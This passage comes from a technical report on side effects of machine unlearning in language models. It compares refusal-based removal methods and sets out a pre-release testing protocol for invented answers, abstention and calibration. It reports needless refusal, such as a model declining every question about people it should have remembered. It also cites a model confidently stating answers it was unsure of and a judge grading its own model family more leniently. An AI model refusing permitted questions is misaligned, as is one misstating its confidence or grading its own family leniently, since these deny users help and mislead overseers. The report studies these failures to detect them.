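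The vectors have to make a refusal more likely than the deleted text without breaking the model's writing. Write *ℓ* for the usual training loss on a possible continuation, which is high when the continuation is unlikely. REDaCT minimises

$$\mathcal L = \ell_{\text{refusal}} + \max(0,\ m_f-\ell_{\text{leak}}) + \max(0,\ \ell_{\text{retain}}-m_r)$$

The second term has no effect once the leaking text is unlikely enough, and the third keeps ordinary reasoning about retained authors reasonably likely. The model invented more answers when the limit *m*ᵣ was 0, because text about other authors competed with the refusal, and it more often became incoherent when the limit was 3 or above. Maccoby and Wang set it to 1.

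With that setting, the DeepSeek model based on Llama declined every question about the forgotten authors, including all 400 in the largest set, and the judge found no inventions or breakdowns. Its combined score for retained authors, real authors and world facts was 0.786, almost the same as the original 0.787. Replies about the target took 5.9% longer overall.

The researchers had already used these questions to train the classifier and the vectors, so they wrote new, indirect questions that each combined about three of the old ones. The model declined 92.9% of the new questions for the smallest forget set, 98.4% for the middle one and all of them for the largest. The smallest set had only about 14 indirect questions, so its failure rate may come from a single incoherent reply.

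REDaCT's refusals are useful to a reader, but they don't show that the model lacks the knowledge. The model still contains every fact, and any leak the classifier missed would reach the reader. Anyone with a copy of the weights could also run the model without REDaCT.

### Refilling the holes

Another approach is to repair the damage, so that there are fewer questions the model can't answer. Ko and colleagues tried this on the model they had unlearned with LLMU. They trained it on harmless questions it had failed, using either ordinary training on the answers or a loss that penalises differences between two models' outputs. The table uses the same 1-to-10 grades as before. "Distant" questions are those their search found further from the target.

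| | Harmful replies on the target | Adjacent questions | Distant questions used in the repair | Newly found distant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0% | 3.45 | not given | 1.13 |
| Ordinary training | 10% | 7.49 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| Matching outputs | 90% | 7.23 | 5.85 | 2.25 |

Both repairs brought the adjacent grade back to about its original level of 7.26, but the researchers had trained on these questions, so the grades don't show whether other adjacent knowledge returned. The harmful replies show that the repair affected more than those questions. Since the repair questions were harmless, the model must have kept much of the harmful knowledge after unlearning.

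Ko and colleagues then tried adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again. Over three rounds, the share of harmful replies stayed at zero. The grade on adjacent questions rose to 6.15, fell to 2.45 and rose again to 4.66, but when they searched again, they kept finding distant questions with average grades close to 1. They conclude that fixing known failures creates new ones.

The swings in the adjacent grade are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look, because repeated runs of LLMU had already varied by about 2 points in a separate experiment. To make room for the failed questions, the researchers also cut the TruthfulQA questions in the retain set from 817 to 117, which could have caused some of the new damage. The results from the new searches are stronger evidence because they appeared in every round. Either way, the repair mainly addresses gibberish, these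 models' most common failure, rather than invented answers.

### Do the admissions reach neighbouring topics?

When asked about a neighbouring topic, a model should answer if it still has the fact and say it doesn't know if the fact has been lost. None of these studies measures both behaviours on neighbouring topics. Gu and colleagues tested ReVa's retained knowledge with general exams. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on questions about neighbouring authors, but measured hallucination only on questions about forgotten ones.

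FASD's figures are the most informative because its retained people come from the same set of fictitious profiles as the forgotten ones. The model declined only 1.2% of the questions about the retained people. Its multiple-choice accuracy on them was 62.3%, which means, after the correction for guessing, that it lacked about half the answers. It therefore seems to have learned to decline when it recognises a forgotten person, not whenever it lacks a fact. This is because, during training, the frozen copy always has the right answer to retained questions in its instructions, so the model learns to answer even when it doesn't know. If unlearning damaged a fact about a retained person, FASD might make the model more likely to guess.

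REDaCT avoids new damage more simply. Its classifier raised no false alarms on the retained authors, so the model's replies about them did not change, and it would guess about them as often as before.

In theory, ReVa could help more with neighbouring topics that unlearning has damaged. In the earlier calculation, a neighbouring concept tended to move in the same direction as the target, but less far. RMU moves the target toward noise, while ReVa moves it toward refusal, so ReVa might make the model more likely to say "I don't know" to a virology question it can no longer answer. But the same shift could make the model decline questions it can still answer. Ko and colleagues tested RMU on the same base model, Zephyr-7B, so their 105 adjacent questions would suit a comparison of RMU with and without ReVa.

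### The cost of announcing a gap

The most visible side effect is needless refusal. Without the retained questions in FASD, the model refused every question about the people it should have remembered. The safety-refusal direction made Llama useless for ordinary requests, even though its MMLU score hardly changed. Smaller errors of this kind would be harder to notice.

An admission of ignorance can also reveal what the developer removed. The FASD model gave the exact reply "I don't know." to 70% of the questions about forgotten people, who make up 5% of the benchmark's profiles, and declined 1.2% of the questions about the rest. If someone asked it one question about each person, and both rates held for the same kind of question, about three-quarters of the people it declined to discuss would be ones it had been trained to forget. That could expose a person's request that a company delete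 their data. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2026), cited by Dang and colleagues, covers detecting traces of unlearning from a model's outputs.

False answers might conceal a removal better than declining to answer, and forget quality, a common measure of forgetting, can favor them. It compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the data. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, Attention-Shifting scored 0.17 and a method called ULD scored 0.89. ULD's example answer was that Evelyn Desmet was born in London. If a model that never saw the data would also guess a city, an unlearned model that guesses will resemble it more than one that declines.

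Better chat training could reduce this conflict. If a model replied "I don't know" to questions about anyone it had no information on, the same reply about a forgotten person would reveal much less. That reply would still stand out for someone famous, because users would expect the model to have an answer.

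## How should the side effects be measured before release?

None of the experiments described so far measured invention, abstention and calibration together on neighbouring topics. A developer could do so before release by combining methods that researchers already use separately. The developer would ask the model the same open-ended questions before and after the removal, on topics at several distances from the removed one, and compare the changes with those in control models. This section uses the example of a chat model from which a developer has removed hazardous virology capabilities.

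### Questions at graded distances

Unlearning can damage knowledge that is close to the target in meaning or in wording, so the questions should vary the two separately. For the virology example, the sets might look like this:

| Set of questions | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmless, about the same organisms | Which influenza enzyme does the drug oseltamivir block? |
| Related field | Which class of antibody crosses the placenta? |
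| Distant biology | Which organelle makes most of a cell's ATP? |
| Unrelated | In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? |
| Shared words, different subject | In which year did the ILOVEYOU computer virus spread? |
| Made-up names | Which animal carries the Tarnow-Hale virus? |

Rinberg and colleagues have released tools that would automate much of the work of building the first four sets. Their search index of Wikipedia takes up about 3 GB and returns the 1,000 articles most similar to a topic in under a second on one graphics processor. Their generator writes multiple-choice questions, so the developer would have to drop the options and rewrite any question that makes no sense without them. Someone who knows the subject would also have to mark which of the nearest articles contain hazardous material, because the removal is meant to erase that material.

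Each question needs one short answer that a grader can check. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent to revise or discard ambiguous questions for their benchmark. For example, the agent revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

Questions about made-up names directly test whether a model abstains, because no specific answer can be right. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of concepts that do not exist, models hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about what a concept meant but on 16.2% of questions about whether it existed. The developer should therefore ask for a detail about a made-up virus, as a user would, rather than ask whether the virus is real.

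Before the removal, the developer asks the original model every question about ten times. A question might count as known if the model gets it right at least nine times, and as unknown if it gets it right at most once. The known questions show which facts the model lost, and whether it now gives false answers in their place or admits it doesn't know. The unknown questions show whether the model has become more likely to guess. If it invents answers to 30% of them before the removal and 50% after, lost knowledge can't explain the increase, because the model didn't know those answers to begin with. Using the same unknown questions both times avoids a weakness of the conditional confabulation rate, which otherwise compares different sets of failed questions before and after.

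Selecting questions this way introduces a small bias because some count as known partly by luck. Even an untouched model would do slightly worse on them the second time, so the baseline should come from a fresh run of the original model. Strict selection also rejects many questions. Only 174 of Anand's 500 candidates passed a similar filter, so a developer might need to write about three candidates for each known question in the final test.

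### Sorting the replies

A judge, usually another language model given the right answer, sorts each reply into correct, wrong, abstaining or incoherent. It should separate "I don't know" from refusals on safety grounds, since removing a capability could increase either one. It should also check any claims that go beyond the question. Otherwise, it would count a reply as correct if it gave the right birth date and then an invented career, a pattern Zare Zade and colleagues saw after NPO.

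How often a model abstains depends partly on its instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell every model to answer only if it is confident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper on benchmark scoring, proposes telling the model how the test scores errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right should answer only if

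$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%.

The developer should run the test both with and without a stated threshold and penalty. The run without them is closer to what users will experience because, as the paper acknowledges, real users rarely state a threshold. Runs with different penalties show whether the model can still answer more cautiously when errors are penalized more, an ability the removal might have impaired.

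### Three sources of confidence

Measuring confidence from token probabilities takes the least compute, but gradient ascent can push these probabilities to extremes. Even when a provider hides them, the developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but Wei and colleagues found such percentages inaccurate. The developer can also measure agreement by asking the question ten times and taking the share of replies that give the most common answer. Agreement can't detect an invented answer that the model repeats every time.

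The developer should collect all three measures, since each can fail in its own way. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, in a surprising number of cases, Claude Opus 5 had confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A low probability or low agreement might reveal some of these cases.

The developer has to measure confidence with the same prompt format before and after the removal, because chat models assign much more confidence to the same answer when it appears in their own turn. Many systems apply a correction to raw confidence. A correction that worked for the original model may not work for the new one, so the developer should report calibration with both the old correction and a newly fitted one. If only the new correction works, the developer has to install it before release.

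### Four numbers at each distance

For each set of questions, the developer reports accuracy, conditional confabulation rate, expected calibration error (ECE) and area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), along with the counts used to calculate them. Averaging over all the sets would hide damage confined to one topic. If questions about viruses made up 5% of the test and accuracy on them fell by 20 points, overall accuracy would fall by only 1 point.

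ECE can improve while a model gets worse. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set correctly with an average confidence of 90%, so its ECE is at least 0.10. After the removal, it answers 50% correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 50%. Its ECE is now zero, but its confidence can't be used to find the wrong answers. AURC would reveal the problem, because it equals the error rate, 0.50, when every answer has the same confidence.

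AURC also depends on the number of errors, but a normalised version removes most of that effect:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}}-\text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}$$

The best value comes from ranking the same answers perfectly, and the random value is the error rate. A result of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 1 means a ranking no better than random. For models A and B in the first section, an AURC of 0.15 gives about 0.89 for A and 0.03 for B, so their rankings differ greatly in quality despite the same raw score.

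Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score that depends on how much probability a model gives to wrong answers and to "I don't know", as well as to the right answer. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 40%. The first spreads the remaining 60% over false answers, while the second puts it on "I don't know". The two models could have the same accuracy, but the second is much safer to use.

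### Models to compare with

The main comparison is with the untouched model. The developer should run that model through the whole test twice, because any difference between the two runs must come from random sampling or from a fault in the test.

A damage-matched control shows how much of the change any equally harmful disturbance would cause. Matching damage on a single score is not enough. Anand's cautious LoRA edits left MMLU unchanged but nearly tripled perplexity, so a control matched only on MMLU would have been far too mild. Anand therefore added noise at five strengths, which gives a curve of side effects against general damage. A removal probably has side effects of its own if it lies well above the curve both when damage is measured by MMLU and when it is measured by perplexity. A control can also be too severe to be useful. When an aggressive LoRA setting wrecked Mistral, noise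 of the same size wrecked the control too.

Anand included one control just for confidence, which rescales the original model's confidence by a single number until it matches the edited model's. If the two models then have the same calibration error, the removal may have done little more than raise or lower confidence.

Comparing the model after removal with one trained without the target data would show how many of the invented answers come from the removal method and how many from lacking the facts. Few developers could afford to retrain a large model for this. They could run the comparison on a smaller model of the same family, although the result might not hold for the larger one.

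### A worked example with 1,000 questions

Suppose the developer asks both models 1,000 hard questions from the related field and counts confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence. The original model makes 300 and the treated model makes 330.

| | Confident error after | No confident error after |
|---|---|---|
| Confident error before | 270 | 30 |
| No confident error before | 60 | 640 |

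Sixty questions became confident errors and 30 stopped being so. With *b* = 60, *c* = 30 and *n* = 1,000, the rise and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n}=0.030, \qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 0.0094$$

The rise is 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.15 to 4.85. McNemar's test uses only the questions that changed, and measures how far they depart from an even split:

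$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{30}{\sqrt{90}}\approx 3.2$$

If the removal had no effect on the overall rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. Asking both models the same questions makes the test much more sensitive. If each model were asked a different set of 1,000 questions, the same rates would give an interval from about −1.1 to 7.1 points, which includes zero.

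The developer should report both counts, 60 newly failed questions and 30 improvements, as well as the difference, because a user who asks one of the 60 isn't helped by improvements elsewhere. Some results would have changed even without the removal, and comparing the two runs of the original model shows how many.

The calculation assumes the questions are independent, which is unlikely if they come in groups. Suppose the developer wrote five questions from each of 200 articles, and the changes within an article have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error is then larger by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1.5, and the interval widens to between 0.3 and 5.7 points. To compute an interval that accounts for this, the developer can resample whole articles rather than single questions.

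Now suppose a damage-matched control makes 315 confident errors on the same questions. On 50 questions, only the treated model makes a confident error; on 35, only the control does. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from −0.3 to 3.3. The developer would have good evidence that the removal increased confident errors, but not that it increased them more than equally damaging noise did.

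Detecting smaller effects takes far more questions. If the result changes on about 9% of questions, as in this example, roughly 780 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3 percentage points. Detecting a rise of 1 point would take about 7,000. Each distance needs that many questions, so a developer with a limited budget may prefer to test three distances with enough questions than ten with too few.

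### Searching for rare failures

A random sample of questions will usually miss a rare failure, even a serious one. An adaptive search like that of Ko and colleagues is better suited to finding such failures, because a second model learns to write questions that the treated model fails. The developer should report the failure rate from this search separately from the averages, since it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

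The developer should run the same search on the original model, with the same budget. If 10,000 attempts find 200 valid failures after the removal and 180 before it, most of the 200 probably have little to do with the removal. The developer should also test each model on the questions the other failed. Questions chosen because the treated model fails them make the original look better, and the reverse test shows how much of that advantage comes from the selection.

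Once the search has found a failure, new questions can show how far it extends. If the treated model invents a side effect for one antiviral drug, the developer could write 20 ordinary questions about that drug and its close relatives. The share the model gets wrong is a fair estimate of its error rate on that narrow topic, unlike the original failure, which was found by searching for errors.

### Follow-up questions, documents and repeated runs

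Testing with single questions can make a model look safer than it is. When asked whether they were sure, the models that Gu and colleagues trained often took back an admission that they did not know the answer. The test should therefore include a neutral follow-up, such as "Do you know the answer?", and several rounds of paraphrased questions. After a wrong answer, the same follow-up shows whether the model corrects the error, repeats it or invents support for it.

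For a system that looks up documents, the developer should retrieve the documents once and give every model the same ones, as Anand did. Any difference in the answers then comes from the models rather than the search. One set of documents should contain about as many contradictions as real search results do, and a second set can contain many more as a stress test. The developer should report the results for the two sets separately, for the same reason as with the adaptive search.

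The intervals above describe one trained model, but Ko and colleagues and Anand both found that side effects can vary widely when only the random seed or the order of the edits changes. A developer who releases one model needs the results for that model, not an average over several. If the developer plans to repeat the removal on later versions, other training runs matter too, because one good result could have been luck. The developer should then report the worst run as well as the average.

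### Judge models that make mistakes

A judge that errs can create a side effect that does not exist. Let *s* be the share of true confabulations that it detects, *f* the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, and *p* the true confabulation rate. The rate it reports is

$$o = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the true rate of confabulation is 5% both before and after the removal, and the judge detects 90% of confabulations. It wrongly flags 2% of the original model's other replies, but 5% of the treated model's, because those are clumsier. The reported rate rises from 6.4% to about 9.3%, almost the same increase as in the worked example, even though the true rate is unchanged.

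To correct for this, people have to grade a random sample of replies from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. The sample must include replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged, so that the graders can find confabulations the judge missed. The judge's error rate has to be estimated separately for each model, because the correction depends on how the two rates differ.

The choice of judge matters too. Jackson and colleagues compared four candidates with human grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash over GPT-5 and two others. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 graded unacceptable behaviour more leniently when told that another instance of Claude was responsible. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but using a judge from a different family than the model being tested avoids the problem. The research organisation RAND has tested several ways to structure automatic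 grading, including splitting a rubric into separate criteria. A judge for this test could likewise check first whether a reply is readable, then whether it answers the question, and then whether the answer is right.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing or refusal

Existing benchmarks can supplement the developer's own questions, but many favour one extreme. Those that score only accuracy, for example, reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested a safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Based on the published scores, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who judged the model only by accuracy would reject the safeguard.

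Other tests reward refusal. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes 100 questions that a model should always decline, so a program that printed only "ABSTAIN" would score 100%. On a separate set of 50 items that includes answerable questions, instructing GPT-4o to abstain eliminated its hallucinations, but the model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

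The index that Jackson and colleagues use subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. The best current models score far above zero, so a model that refused everything would now compare poorly with them. But a badly damaged model with a negative score could still raise it by refusing more.

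One way to catch needless abstention is to require a minimum accuracy. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The known questions in the developer's own test serve the same purpose, since every needless "I don't know" lowers accuracy on them. This check is especially important when the test also includes made-up names, because *PhantomBench* found that models that abstained more on nonexistent concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of all questions.

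The developer also has to state how the test scores blocked requests. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Artificial Analysis counted those replacement answers in Fable 5's score. Another testing firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The same removal could appear to cause invented answers, refusals or no change, depending on the scoring rule.

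### What laboratories report

Laboratories describe their pre-release tests in system cards. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic measured factual hallucination with the public part of AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. The model's net score was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. The card also breaks the replies down into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which is much more informative than accuracy alone.

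OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test based on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The test measures how often a new reply contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The comparison may also favour GPT-6 Astra. If many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test contains questions chosen because that model answered them incorrectly.

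Both cards' sections on hallucination compare a new model with older ones, which differ from it in so many ways that nobody could attribute a change in hallucination to one intervention. Neither section gives a calibration figure or compares a model before and after a targeted removal.

Anthropic has said that it experimented with selectively reducing cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes that model's relative weakness at cyberattacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. Avoiding training differs from removing knowledge, but it might also make a model invent answers on nearby topics. Before releasing a commercial model, a laboratory could test for this by training two smaller models, one with the restriction and one without, and asking both about ordinary network security or virology.

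Laboratories should also test the complete system. Anthropic ran its hallucination tests on Mythos 5.1, but the general public uses Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with these safeguards on, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5. A student with a harmless virology question might therefore get an answer from a model that the published hallucination figure does not cover.

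### Who should set the limits

Whether a side effect is acceptable depends on what a wrong answer costs. Models A and B from the first section each gave 50 right answers out of 100, but A gave 10 wrong answers and B gave 45. The original gave 80 right and 5 wrong. The table scores each model as right answers minus *L* times wrong answers:

| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Original | Model A | Model B |
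|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 40 | 5 |
| 3 | 65 | 20 | −85 |
| 9 | 35 | −40 | −355 |

A negative score means that users would be better off with a model that declined every question. Model A is worth using as long as a wrong answer does less than five times as much harm as a right answer does good. The limit is about 1.1 times for Model B and 16 times for the original model. Model A could therefore be a reasonable study aid but a poor source of drug doses.

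Developers are poorly suited to choose *L* on their own. They know the model best, but they have an interest in releasing it and may know little about the work people will use it for. For medical use, clinicians could estimate how much harm different errors would do, and a hospital could then set a stricter limit than the developer's. An outside evaluator could keep some of the questions secret and check the results. Whoever sets the limits should publish them before the test, because a developer who has seen the results can choose a limit that the model meets.

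A fixed minimum score is not enough by itself, because scores depend on how hard the questions are. On SimpleQA, four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they answered without the consistency check, so a model could fail such a limit even with nothing removed. A second limit, on the increase in confident errors since the removal, addresses the side effects more directly. The developer should compare this limit with the top of the confidence interval rather than with the estimate. In the worked example, the estimated rise is 3 points and the interval ends at 4.85, so the model would pass a limit of 5 points but fail a limit of 4. If it failed, the developer would need either more questions or a better removal.

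Areas of medicine close to the removed biology need the strictest limits on side effects and their own test questions. A score for medicine as a whole might barely change if the removal damaged only knowledge of infectious diseases. One such score comes from HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on it, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adjusts the score for length because longer replies have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. Without that adjustment, a removal that made replies longer could raise the score while adding false details.

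The most dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, should be counted separately. If a model makes no such error on *n* independent questions, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 answers with no dangerous errors, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such answers.

Invented answers cause different harms in other fields. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, and one court had imposed sanctions of more than $110,000. A model with computer-security knowledge removed might be safe for a hospital but unsafe for a bank's network team.

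A developer may still be able to release a model that fails a limit for one use. They could leave the capability out and either require the system to quote a retrieved document for every claim about infectious disease or send questions on that subject to a person. The developer would have to test the system again with that safeguard, since Anand's edited models often followed misleading documents.
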